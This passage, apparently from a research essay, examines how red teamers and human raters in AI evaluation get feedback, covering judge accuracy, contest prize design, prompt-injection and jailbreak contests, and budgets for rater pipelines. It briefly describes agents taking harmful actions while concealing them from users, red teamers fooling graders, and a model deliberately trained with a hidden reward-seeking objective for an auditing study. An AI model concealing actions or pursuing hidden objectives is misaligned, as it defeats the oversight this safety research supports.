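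The model's reply can also mislead. The 2025 contest tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. For most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign of it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, but its final message met the conditions in only about 53% of those. A red teamer who checked only the action would have counted almost twice as many successes as the organisers did.

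### Disagreement about what counts as success

Ganguli and colleagues had red teamers rate their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation, and by these ratings they succeeded about 35% of the time. Three other people reviewed each of 1,000 conversations. Agreement among the red teamer and the three reviewers was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the scale to a yes or no raised this to 0.49, and leaving out the red teamer's rating raised it to 0.55. Some attacks asked for things like weapons instructions, which workers without special knowledge couldn't assess.

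The choice of judge affected the conclusions. By the workers' own ratings, larger models were no harder to break than smaller ones, but by the harmlessness model's scores, models trained with human feedback became harder to break as they grew.

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) used a more careful procedure. At Google DeepMind, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations in which they tried to make a model break a particular rule. Two other people rated, on a four-point scale, whether the model had broken the rule, and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read the conversation and both sets of reasons, then gave another rating. Agreement was still moderate, at 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha.

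Some of the disagreement was about the rules themselves, such as whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke a rule, and whether a model was at fault when the attacker had tricked it. A developer can decide such questions and tell everyone the decision. People from the group under attack were also more likely to judge that the model had broken the hate speech rule (50% of cases, compared with 41% for people outside the group). A red teamer who gets only a verdict may therefore learn as much about the judge's background as about the attack. The arbitrators' written reasons would be much more useful feedback, because they explain what the dispute was about.

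### How often automatic judges are wrong

People can't judge a million attempts quickly, so most large projects use software to judge them. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of software matters by running eight automatic judges from published research on the same model replies. One of the researchers also labelled 1,040 of the replies by hand, using a written guideline, and found 48 successful attacks.

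The automatic judges' success rates for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while the human labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. These are the results for four of the judges across both models:

| Automatic judge | Successes found, out of 48 | Failed attacks wrongly counted as successes | Share of "success" verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 40% |
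| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 45 | 20 | 31% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 78% |

OpenAI Moderation wrongly marked some of one model's replies as successful attacks. Most of these were refusals, mainly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool scores a reply without seeing the request, so it can flag a refusal for mentioning a bomb. A red teamer who used it for feedback would see "success" when the model had behaved well. The tool also has no category for misinformation, which accounts for 23 of the 35 successful attacks it missed.

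A language model that was given written criteria and answered yes or no agreed best with the human labels (Cohen's kappa 0.81). If the model gives a score instead, someone must also choose the cutoff for success. One judge scored replies from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes but 1.3% when only 5s did.

A single person's labels are a shaky reference, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge, and the two models were small and old. The mistakes would still matter in a contest. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, and the other 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes. A team could run several cheap judges and send people only the replies on which they disagree, which would have cut the reading here by almost 90%. Those people also need relevant knowledge. Wan and colleagues point out that a programmer can tell whether code would work but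 may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

Recent contests use more than one check. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest run by Gray Swan, a security company, with the UK AI Security Institute. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models. An AI judge gave the first verdict, and red teamers could appeal to human experts. In a later contest, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a language model scored its final message. When the harm is a definite action, such as sending a payment, a program's check is much harder to dispute than an opinion about the text.

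In the later contest, red teamers saw the model's reply immediately but got a verdict only if they asked for one. They requested verdicts on 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 of those passed, or roughly one in eight. So red teamers are often wrong about whether an attempt succeeded, although some probably submitted attempts they doubted would pass. If they recorded their confidence with each submission, as other raters can, they would see how well calibrated they are.

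### Red teamers who learn to please the judge

Red-teamers who find a weakness in the judge that grades their attempts get rewarded for it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a paid programme that Anthropic ran to test filters that block answers about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people, and 183 took an active part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They had to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions, ideally with one universal jailbreak, a method that works on almost every question in a subject.

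An AI grader compared each answer with a list of facts that a model without safeguards would have given. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average score. For most of the programme, red teamers could submit a report, learn which of their answers had passed, and try once more.

No red teamer got all ten questions past the grader. In the most serious reports, red teamers usually succeeded by exploiting the grader. Some got answers to harmless-sounding versions of the questions, and others got very long answers that scored points through length. Sharma and colleagues think many of these high-scoring answers were much less useful to a criminal than their scores suggest. They conclude that attackers target a system's weakest part, which here was the evaluation.

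The red teamers learned only which answers had passed, not the scores, and had one retry. Faster feedback would make a judge easier to exploit. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 2% of failed attacks, about the rate for Llama Guard 3 in Wan and colleagues' test. If the mistakes are independent, someone who submits 50 failed attacks has a 64% chance of at least one false success. Real mistakes aren't independent, because they have causes, and someone who works out the cause can repeat the false success every time.

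Anthropic's next test, in February 2025, used a much faster judge, an automatic grader. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) invited the public to attack an improved system by getting through eight questions in order. The test attracted 339 people and more than 300,000 chats. Anthropic noted that the grader gave participants faster feedback than a real criminal would get, since a criminal could check dangerous instructions only by trying them out. An easy test of this kind is useful for finding out whether a system can withstand a determined attack, but less useful for estimating how much harm the attacks would do.

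People reviewed the results to decide the prizes. Four participants passed all eight levels, but Anthropic decided that only one had a universal jailbreak and that another was borderline. The simplest remedy for a judge that red teamers can fool is to have software give the quick verdict and people read the few results that carry large rewards. Gray Swan's organisers used a variation of this after their first contest, putting the successful attacks through a stricter AI judge before choosing 4,700 for a lasting benchmark.

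A second remedy is to pay red teamers for reporting the grader's mistakes. A red teamer who notices that the grader counts a harmless answer as a successful attack can profit from the error or report it, and a small reward makes reporting more attractive. The developer can then use the example to correct the grader.

Judges can also wrongly reject real successes. Anthropic found that its grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those on the fourth question. Most participants ran the grader again. Only 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result, but Anthropic regraded the work of two people who had reached the last question and failed. Like other raters, red teamers need a way to appeal, especially when a prize depends on one verdict.

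Explanations need more care here than in ordinary rating. If the subject is a chemical weapon, explaining what the model's answer lacked would teach the red teamer how to make the weapon. Feedback on such questions should be limited to a pass or fail, but the developer can explain its general rules in advance.

### Severity, and prizes that reward counting

A red teamer may get the same verdict of "success" for eliciting an insult as for eliciting a leaked medical record. Wan and colleagues suggest asking separately whether the model did what was requested and whether the result could cause harm. A model that writes an obviously absurd fake news story has complied with the request without doing much damage. A short grade on each question would show red teamers whether they had found harmful output or only compliance.

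Payment often rewards the number of findings. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, and some workers reused a fill-in-the-blank request to produce many attempts with little thought. The 2025 Gray Swan contest offered $171,800 in prizes for the total number of successes, speed and being first to break a model, which brought in more than 62,000 successes. This helped collect a large and varied set of attacks, but it gave red teamers little reason to spend a week on one dangerous failure.

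Paying the same amount for every success can reward red teamers for finding mild failures instead of serious ones. In a hypothetical contest that pays $10 per success, a red teamer could spend an afternoon finding 30 mild failures, or trying to make a banking agent send a customer's money to a stranger, with a one-in-ten chance of success. The mild failures would earn $300, and the attempt at a serious one would earn $1 on average. If the contest instead paid $1 for a mild failure and $2,000 for a serious one, the mild failures would earn $30 and the serious attempt would earn $200 on average.

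The main set-ups differ a good deal in what they paid for:

| Project | Red teamers | Who decided success | What the pay rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 crowd workers | The red teamer; reviewers for a sample | Conversations completed (hours for a few workers) |
| Weidinger and colleagues | 225 people | Two raters and sometimes an arbitrator | Time spent |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Nearly 2,000 people | AI judge, with human appeals | Number of successes, speed and first successes |
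| Sharma and colleagues | 183 active people | AI grader | Number of the ten questions answered |
| Anthropic | 339 people | AI grader, then Anthropic | First to pass all levels; first universal jailbreak |

Anthropic's two programmes came closest to paying for severity. The first paid up to $15,000 per report, with more for methods that got answers to more questions, since a method that gets ten dangerous answers is worse than one that gets two. The public test offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues point out that red teamers earned their money as soon as an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's. This left them no financial reason to look for more dangerous answers. A scale that keeps rising above the pass mark would remove that problem.

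The rate of high-risk findings is also a better headline figure than a count of all findings, because red teamers can't inflate it by repeating a mild failure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports on a later version of Anthropic's filters that faced the same kind of testing. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, red teamers found one high-risk weakness, which took 30 hours to find. That is 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation of filters, though one finding is too few to measure a rate precisely.

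Part of the severity grade can be automated. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model in their contest. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Contest organisers could tell a red teamer within minutes how many other models an attack works on, and pay more for attacks that work on more of them. A person would still have to judge how bad the consequences would be, because this test measures only how powerful an attack is.

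### When everyone attacks the same weakness

Red teamers have good reason to repeat an attack that works. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the organisers removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, but changing one word was enough to make an attack count as new. Afterwards, they used software to group attacks with nearly the same wording. The largest group had 63 attacks, all from one person, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A contest that paid per attack would have paid that person 63 times for one idea. Three more groups also had a single author each.

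It is useful for a developer to know that one weakness affects 21 scenarios, but finding them becomes a problem if red teamers stop looking for other weaknesses. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) warned that people who write examples against a particular model may concentrate on a few of its properties. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) found a related problem in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a live model to fool. Models trained on the questions written to fool a model usually did better on other questions of that kind, but worse on a varied set of ordinary tests. Feedback from the live model had apparently led the writers towards a special kind of question. The study concerned training data for question answering, so it is only indirect evidence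 about searches for harmful behaviour.

Telling red teamers quickly when they submit a duplicate would reduce the repetition. The software that Dziemian and colleagues used after their contest could also run during one. When a red teamer submits a near copy of an earlier attack, the tool might display: "This works, but it closely matches a finding we already have. It earns full credit only if it causes a more serious failure." Matching by wording can miss duplicates, because two very different texts can exploit the same weakness. A person should check any notice that would deny someone a prize.

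Changing the target also keeps people exploring. Dynabench began using two differently built models at once so that its examples wouldn't fit only one of them. Gray Swan's 2025 contest introduced new scenarios and agents each week for four weeks. In the later contest, each participant saw the models under random names and in a random order, which kept people from all starting with the same famous model.

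The most direct method is to assign topics. Weidinger and colleagues gave each red teamer a rule to make the model break, a type of use such as entertainment or looking something up, and a level of aggressiveness. For rules about hate and stereotypes, they also assigned a demographic group to target. Red teamers chose the exact topic themselves. Their conversations mostly concentrated where the researchers had intended, on gender stereotypes, racial bias and medical subjects. In two earlier projects with open instructions, conversations had clustered in areas that weren't the main targets. Red teamers were also paid by the hour, so they didn't lose money by working on a hard assignment.

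This comparison used data from projects that differed in many other ways, so it can't isolate the effect of the assignments. Assigned topics also cover only what the designer has thought of, and none of the three sets of conversations fully matched the failures that real users had reported. Weidinger and colleagues expect that specialists may find detailed instructions restrictive. Open instructions can leave gaps too, and those used by Ganguli and colleagues produced no attacks on the models' ability to write code. A sensible compromise is to assign most of the work and leave some of each person's time free, with a bonus for failures that fit no existing category.

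### Reporting the fix and testing it again

Red teamers who never hear what happened to a finding can't tell whether it was useful. In Dynabench's hate speech project, trained analysts spent four rounds writing text to fool a model and got feedback throughout. After each round, the researchers retrained the model on that text and the analysts attacked the new version, so they could see for themselves which of their old tricks had stopped working.

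According to Lee and Kahng's *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2026), developers often treat red teaming as a separate exercise whose findings never reach a lasting set of tests. Lee and Kahng built a tool for people who write instructions for AI applications. When a user marks a reply as wrong, the tool asks for a reason, suggests similar cases for the user to label, and adds them all to a growing test set. After the user revises the instructions, the tool reruns the test set and shows the old and new replies. In a study, 16 people wrote more detailed instructions and built larger test sets with this tool than with a simpler one.

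Lee and Kahng's users attacked and repaired their own applications. A developer working with outside red teamers would have to send them the results. The message can be short: "We retrained the model. Your attack worked 12 times out of 20 before and 0 times out of 50 now. Can you find a variation that still works?" The last question is needed because the model may have learned only to recognise the exact text of the original attack.

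Repeating the old attack many times is important because models don't always respond in the same way. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. If an attack works half the time, one failure after a fix proves little, but five failures in a row would happen only 3% of the time if the fix had done nothing. For an attack that works one time in ten, it takes 29 failures in a row to get that chance below 5%.

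The retest should include harmless requests too, because a model that refuses everything would pass every other test. The prototype that Anthropic's first red teamers attacked would have refused about 44% of ordinary user traffic. The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* stopped 0.05% of such traffic, so the red teamers were attacking a system that a company could use.

Developers can't always fix a weakness immediately. Anthropic left its filters unchanged throughout the public test so that people could look for weaknesses in a single system, although with real users it would have responded to attacks as they happened. Changes partway through a test make the results hard to interpret, as they do with ratings that compare models. Repeated contests avoid this problem because developers can make repairs between rounds. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan's contest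 ran again in the first quarter of 2026, then in April, June, July and August, followed by a three-week public competition with large prizes. New rounds usually bring new scenarios and models, so a red teamer whose earlier attack now fails can't tell whether a repair worked or the target changed. Including a few old scenarios in each round would help.

### Learning from what nobody found

Red teamers can't learn what they missed from any of this. If a team spends 1,736 hours and finds one serious weakness, the system may be very strong, or the team may have been looking in the wrong places. Planted cases measure what raters miss when they read transcripts, and red teamers can have an equivalent.

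*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. The model was to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, including things they score highly by mistake. Four teams who didn't know this then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. The three that succeeded could examine its internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it.

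The researchers knew the hidden objective, so they could tell each team definitely whether its diagnosis was right, which no judge in a public contest can do. Their verdict covered the whole investigation, including the leads a team dropped, rather than a single reply, as in a contest. The team that failed learned that its kind of access might not be enough. With only four teams and one model, though, differences in skill could also explain the result.

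In such a game, as with ratings, each team should commit to a diagnosis, its evidence and a confidence level before the organisers give any feedback. If a team could submit guesses all day and hear whether each one was closer, it might reach the answer without learning how to investigate, and nobody can give such hints in a real audit. Once the team has committed, the organisers could reveal the objective and go through the points where the team had the right clue but misread it. They should also check any other faults the team reported.

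Training a model with a hidden objective takes far more work than editing a transcript, so most teams will need something simpler. They could give an agent one instruction that makes it break a rule under particular circumstances, and ask red teamers to find those circumstances. If eight out of ten succeed within a day, a day without findings on the real system is stronger evidence that it has no similar fault. As with planted transcripts, real faults may be harder to find, so the figure is probably an upper limit on how often the same people would catch them.

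## Assembling the pipeline and testing that feedback helps

A team with reference answers, a feedback schedule, a bonus scheme and planted cases still has to combine them into one process and test whether that process improves ratings. OpenAI published two such processes a year apart. Its raters did much better in the second, but OpenAI changed so much in between that nobody can tell how much the feedback contributed.

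### OpenAI's raters in 2019 and 2020

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), raters chose the best of four machine-written summaries of a Reddit post or news article. The researchers hired the raters through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and gave it written instructions and about 100 examples. Scale had a few trusted raters judge many items. When several of them agreed on an item, Scale added it to everyone's work as a hidden test item, known as gold. Scale dropped freelancers who did badly on the gold items. These items came from the original model, so they stood out more as training changed the style of the summaries.

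Afterwards, two of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 items themselves. On the Reddit posts, a researcher and a rater picked the same summary 38% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. (The paper's main text gives 46%, but its detailed results show that 46% is how often two raters agreed with each other.)

Raters agreed with each other more than with the researchers, possibly because they shared the shortcut of checking whether a summary copied the post. That check is quick, and their instructions told them to mark down inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. The model learned to copy whole sentences, and raters preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that raters were not judging the quality the researchers had in mind. The researchers also collected ratings while the model trained, so by the time Scale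 identified a weak rater, some of that person's ratings had already gone into the reward model.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked much more closely with their raters. They judged many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few raters before writing the full instructions. New raters did paid practice, and on some items they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Raters continued only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. In the main work, 10–20% of each rater's items were also judged by other raters, so the researchers could show raters where they disagreed with others. The researchers also ran a chat room and office hours, held occasional video calls, and dismissed the weakest raters.

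Raters now agreed with researchers 77% of the time. But they were choosing between two summaries, so guessing would give 50%. To compare the years, the last two rows of this table show how far agreement got from the guessing rate towards 100%:

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries to choose from | 4 | 2 |
| Agreement from guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Rater and researcher agree | 38% | 77% |
| Two researchers agree | 61% | 73% |
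| Rater and researcher, adjusted for guessing | 17% | 54% |
| Two researchers, adjusted for guessing | 48% | 46% |

After correcting for guessing, the researchers agreed with each other about equally in both years, so the judgements were probably about equally hard. The raters therefore did get closer to the researchers. But they had also passed an entrance test, followed better instructions and worked in large batches that left time for checks, and some came from other sources. The 2020 figure also leaves out comparisons where either person had no preference. Any of these changes could have raised agreement without feedback.

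Discussion had the most striking effect. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. That figure covers only researchers, and they could have agreed on wrong answers.

### What developers disclose now

OpenAI now says much less about the people who help train its main models. In December 2025, the Stanford research centre CRFM published its *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which lists "Not disclosed" for where OpenAI gets new data made by people, what instructions it gives them, and how it pays and protects them. This secrecy is common. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), all the companies in the index's first edition, in 2023, were opaque about data labour.

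Teams that release their data publicly say more about how they train raters. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, all raters went through a calibration phase with individual reports and group debriefings. Raters for *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, had to score at least 80% on items the researchers had labelled, and those who fell short got more training.

One of the fullest accounts is in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents preferences from about 3,600 people in five countries. Raters did ten practice tasks, and 9.4% of the tasks in this phase were attention tests in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt. Raters worked in groups of 500, and a group could begin the real work only after it passed 85% of its attention tests and auditors rated 85% of its sampled written reasons as medium or high quality. In the real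 work, raters had to explain 28% of their choices. The team says it mainly gave raters more guidance, but it also removed more than 350 of them. Every rater went through the same process, so here too nobody can separate the effect of guidance from that of removals.

A team that cares about subtle errors needs harder gold items than these attention tests, and a way to learn whether feedback on the harder items works.

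### A pipeline for 20 raters and 10,000 outputs

Suppose a company wants 20 raters to check 10,000 chatbot answers for serious errors. Each rating takes six minutes and consists of a yes or no, a confidence level and a sentence describing what is wrong. Ziegler and colleagues recommended asking for a description of the problem, because two people who disagree about which flaw is worst may still agree that both flaws are real.

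**References.** An expert panel judges 540 candidate items, some with planted errors, at about 2.3 readings per item and ten minutes per reading. The team drops items that remain contested, assumed here to be a fifth of them, and keeps 430. In some fields it would lose far more. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) had three psychiatrists with similar training rate AI answers using the same calibrated rubric, and their reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Contested items can serve a different purpose. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected people's rankings of answers to contested prompts, along with the values behind those rankings.

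**Training.** Each rater judges 30 items, half of them flawed, and sees the answer and an explanation after each one. The last 20 items serve as a test with a pass mark of 16. With so few items, a rater who is right 85% of the time would fail 17% of the time, and one who is right 70% of the time would pass 24% of the time. Extra practice is a fairer response to a failure than dismissal.

**Live work.** Over five weeks, each rater gets 700 items in random order:

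- 500 ordinary answers that no one else has to rate
- 50 additional ratings of answers that other raters also judge, so that 500 of the 10,000 answers get three ratings
- 50 visible gold items, each followed by an explanation
- 100 hidden gold items, which the team uses only for measurement and never for feedback

Half of the gold items contain an error, so at least 11% of the items in each rater's queue are flawed, which should help keep raters alert to rare failures. As Liu and colleagues recommend, the gold items have near-certain answers and look like ordinary work. They come from the model under review so that they don't stand out as Scale's gold items did.

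**Meetings and appeals.** *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), a study of meeting summaries, held two meetings with its raters in the first working week and one a week after that. This project follows the same schedule, with six half-hour meetings. Raters can also appeal against corrections. Handling 20 disputes takes about five hours of expert time.

Raters also need a way to stop a training run. In 2019, a programming error at OpenAI reversed the sign of the reward, and overnight a model learned to write only sexually explicit text, which the raters were marking as very bad. The researchers were asleep at the time. Ziegler and colleagues later suggested letting any rater halt training.

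Professional raters earned £22.59 an hour, roughly $30, for *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a dataset of scored explanations. At $30 an hour for raters and an assumed $100 for experts, the budget is:

| Part of the pipeline | Ratings | Rater hours | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rating of each output | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | $30,000 |
| Two extra ratings of 500 outputs | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | $3,000 |
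| Training, with explanations | 600 | 100 | 19 | $4,900 |
| Visible gold, with explanations | 1,000 | 150 | 129 | $17,400 |
| Hidden gold | 2,000 | 200 | 96 | $15,600 |
| Meetings and appeals | – | 60 | 8 | $2,600 |
| Total | 14,600 | 1,610 | 252 | $73,500 |

The pipeline costs more than twice as much as collecting one rating per output. About $25,000 of the extra pays for feedback and about $19,000 for measurement. The budget leaves out expert checks of the real errors that raters flag, since the company needs those checks anyway.

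As with Nangia and colleagues' question writers, a second round would be cheaper, because the raters would already be trained and each would have seen only half of the 200 hidden items. If the model hadn't changed, another 10,000 outputs would cost about $59,000. The visible items would need replacing.

### How many ratings a test needs

The company can use the hidden gold to find out whether the $25,000 is well spent, but it shouldn't expect to learn much about individual raters. If a rater gets 80% of 50 gold items right, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. With 100 items, it is still 8 points. Half of the 100 hidden items contain errors, so each rater's hit rate is based on only 50 items.

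Comparing groups works better. Suppose a random half of the raters get feedback and the other half do the same gold items without seeing the answers. For the usual standard, a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of independent ratings needed in each group is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is accuracy without feedback and p₂ is accuracy with it. For a rise from 80% to 85%, this gives about 900.

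But 100 ratings from one person aren't independent, because a good rater is right more often on all of them. If each rater judges m hidden items and true accuracy varies between raters with a standard deviation of s, the number of raters needed in each group is

J = 7.84 × [2s² + (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / m] / (p₂ − p₁)²

These are the results with s at 5 percentage points and m at 100:

| Accuracy without and with feedback | Independent ratings per group | Raters per group |
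|---|---|---|
| 55% and 65% | 370 | 8 |
| 80% and 85% | 900 | 25 |
| 80% and 82% | 6,000 | 160 |

The gain in the top row is about as large as the one Milička and colleagues found, but their participants started near the guessing rate, so it would be a mistake to plan on a gain that large. The gain in the bottom row is about as large as the effect of the bonus that Laux and colleagues tested. A company with 20 raters, ten in each group, could not detect a gain that small and would probably miss even a five-point gain.

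Even with unlimited gold items, a test of a five-point gain would need 16 raters in each group, because some raters are better at the job than others.

### Randomising kinds of task

The company can get around the shortage of raters by giving everyone feedback on some kinds of task and not others. For example, half of the gold items might involve citations and the other half calculations. Ten raters, chosen at random, get feedback on citations, and the other ten get it on calculations. Each rater's accuracy with feedback can then be compared with their own accuracy without it, which removes most of the effect of differences in ability. The 2,000 hidden ratings divide into 1,000 with feedback and 1,000 without, just enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%.

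This design may underestimate the effect of feedback. A rater who learns from feedback on citations to check every claim against its source may start checking calculations the same way, so accuracy would rise on both. If the company expects its feedback to teach general habits, it should randomise raters instead and recruit more of them, perhaps by running the test across several projects.

Either design needs a few safeguards. Everyone gets the same initial training, so the test measures only the effect of the later feedback. The hidden items begin in the second week, after the feedback has had time to work. Raters who get feedback on different things meet separately, so that lessons don't spread between groups. The analysis includes everyone who started, so that the results don't mix learning with selection, as Nangia and colleagues' results did.

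The company should also report the hit rate and the false alarm rate separately, in case the feedback only makes raters flag more.

Two later tests are worth adding, to check whether the gain lasts and whether it carries over to a new model. In the first, each rater judges 50 new hidden items a few weeks after feedback stops. In the second, each rater judges 50 more from the company's next model. If the gain disappears on the new model, the raters had learned the old model's habits, and the feedback needs to teach checks that work on any model. With 100 new reference items for each test, the two cost about $15,600 together. They can detect only large changes, of about seven points, because each provides only 500 ratings with feedback and 500 without.

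### Teaching raters or correcting their scores

Some rating errors can be corrected without the rater changing anything. If a rater scores every answer one point too low on a seven-point scale, the error is consistent, and a team that knows about it can add the point back.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, did a more careful version of this with a rater model from item response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams. For any two neighbouring scores, k − 1 and k, the model gives

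log( P(k) / P(k − 1) ) = θ − δ − ρ − τ

where θ is the quality of the output, δ is the strictness of the criterion and ρ is the severity of the rater. The last term, τ, is how hard it is to get from one score to the next with that particular rater, so it picks up people who avoid the ends of the scale. If an average rater is equally likely to give a summary 4 or 5, a rater whose severity is 0.5 will give it the 5 only 38% of the time.

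The two researchers applied this correction to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI collected for the 2020 project, in which 15 raters scored news summaries from 19 sources. In the raw averages, a model called T5 scored higher than the models OpenAI had trained on human feedback. After the correction, two of the human-feedback models ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. Harsh raters, including one who seldom left the middle of the scale, had scored one of those two models.

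The new ranking is tentative, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their work a proof of concept. They fitted the model separately to each source because a joint version didn't work, which makes comparisons between sources less reliable. Many summaries also had only one rater. The method requires raters to score some of the same outputs, ideally with three to five ratings per output, which is one reason the worked pipeline has a shared pool.

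Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects each rater's use of the scale with much less overlap. The method starts from a reward model's score for an answer and fits a line that converts it into the score a particular rater would give. A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so the method pulls it towards the average rater's line. The weight on the rater's own line is

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is how much raters really differ and V is the uncertainty in this rater's estimate. (This τ has nothing to do with the one in the exam model.) Suppose raters' baselines differ with a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale, and single ratings vary by 20. A rater whose first five ratings average 12 points above expectations gets a correction of 6.7 points. If the average is still 12 after 50 ratings, the correction is 11.1.

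Raj tested this on 1,394 people in PRISM, a public set of ratings, and it reduced the error in predicting their scores by 8.6%. It needs at least five ratings per rater. It made predictions worse for 28% of raters and failed badly with some underlying models. It also can't change which of two answers a rater appears to prefer, because an upward-sloping line keeps scores in the same order. The reward model picked the preferred answer 68.3% of the time both before and after.

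Statistical correction in general has that limit. It can remove the effect of a rater's harshness, but it can't reveal an invented court case that the rater never noticed. A team can estimate how many errors its raters missed, but someone has to read the answers better to find which ones contain them. Correction therefore suits scores, averages and comparisons between models, but raters need teaching to find individual errors.

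Feedback and severity correction can also interfere with each other. Raj's correction held up when early ratings were used to predict later ones, presumably because raters' habits were stable, but feedback is meant to change those habits. If a team tells a harsh rater in week three to be more generous and still adds the week-one correction, the corrected ratings will be too high, so the team has to estimate severity again after each round of feedback. It may be simpler to leave harmless differences in severity alone and focus the feedback on missed errors.

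Rater models can still help a team decide whom to talk to. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the most extreme 5% of raters for retraining. In a pool of 20, that rule would always flag about one person, even if everyone were doing well. A fixed limit on severity therefore makes more sense for small teams.

### When everyone learns the same mistake

Feedback that teaches all raters the same lessons makes them more likely to make the same mistakes, and testing each rater's accuracy won't reveal this. For instance, raters who have learned to check that every cited case exists may all stop there and miss a real case that says the opposite of what the chatbot claims.

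Averaging removes errors only when they differ. If n raters judge the same item and their errors have an average correlation of r, their votes are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine AI models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Weighting the votes more cleverly closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved.

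These were AI models, and people seem to be more varied. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same questions are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. But those people had no common training. Giving raters the same examples, explanations and weekly meetings may push them towards the figure for AI models, though nobody seems to have measured how far.

An invented example shows what is at stake. Three raters judge each item and the majority decides. Before feedback each is right 80% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1. Feedback raises each rater to 85%, but may also raise the correlation:

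| | Correlation of errors | One rater | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 0.1 | 80% | 88.6% |
| After, errors as varied as before | 0.1 | 85% | 93.0% |
| After, errors more alike | 0.4 | 85% | 90.4% |
| After, errors nearly the same | 0.7 | 85% | 87.7% |

The calculation assumes that the three raters share a single verdict on a fraction r of items and judge independently on the rest. In the last row, the panel has got worse even though every rater has improved.

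Extra ratings are the main alternative to feedback, so the correlation also affects which is the better buy. The $25,000 that the worked pipeline spends on feedback would pay for about 8,300 more ratings, enough for a second opinion on about 6,300 outputs and a third whenever the first two disagreed. If raters were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, average accuracy over all 10,000 outputs would rise by about six points, slightly more than the company hopes to gain from feedback. Real gains are smaller. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, replacing one rater with a majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Independent errors would have given 81%, although some of the shortfall may reflect the researchers' own inconsistency.

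A team can check for shared mistakes with the hidden gold it already has. In the worked pipeline, any two raters have about 50 hidden items in common, which is too few to judge a single pair but enough for an average over all 190 pairs. If raters' errors become more alike only on the kind of task that gets feedback, the feedback is probably the cause.

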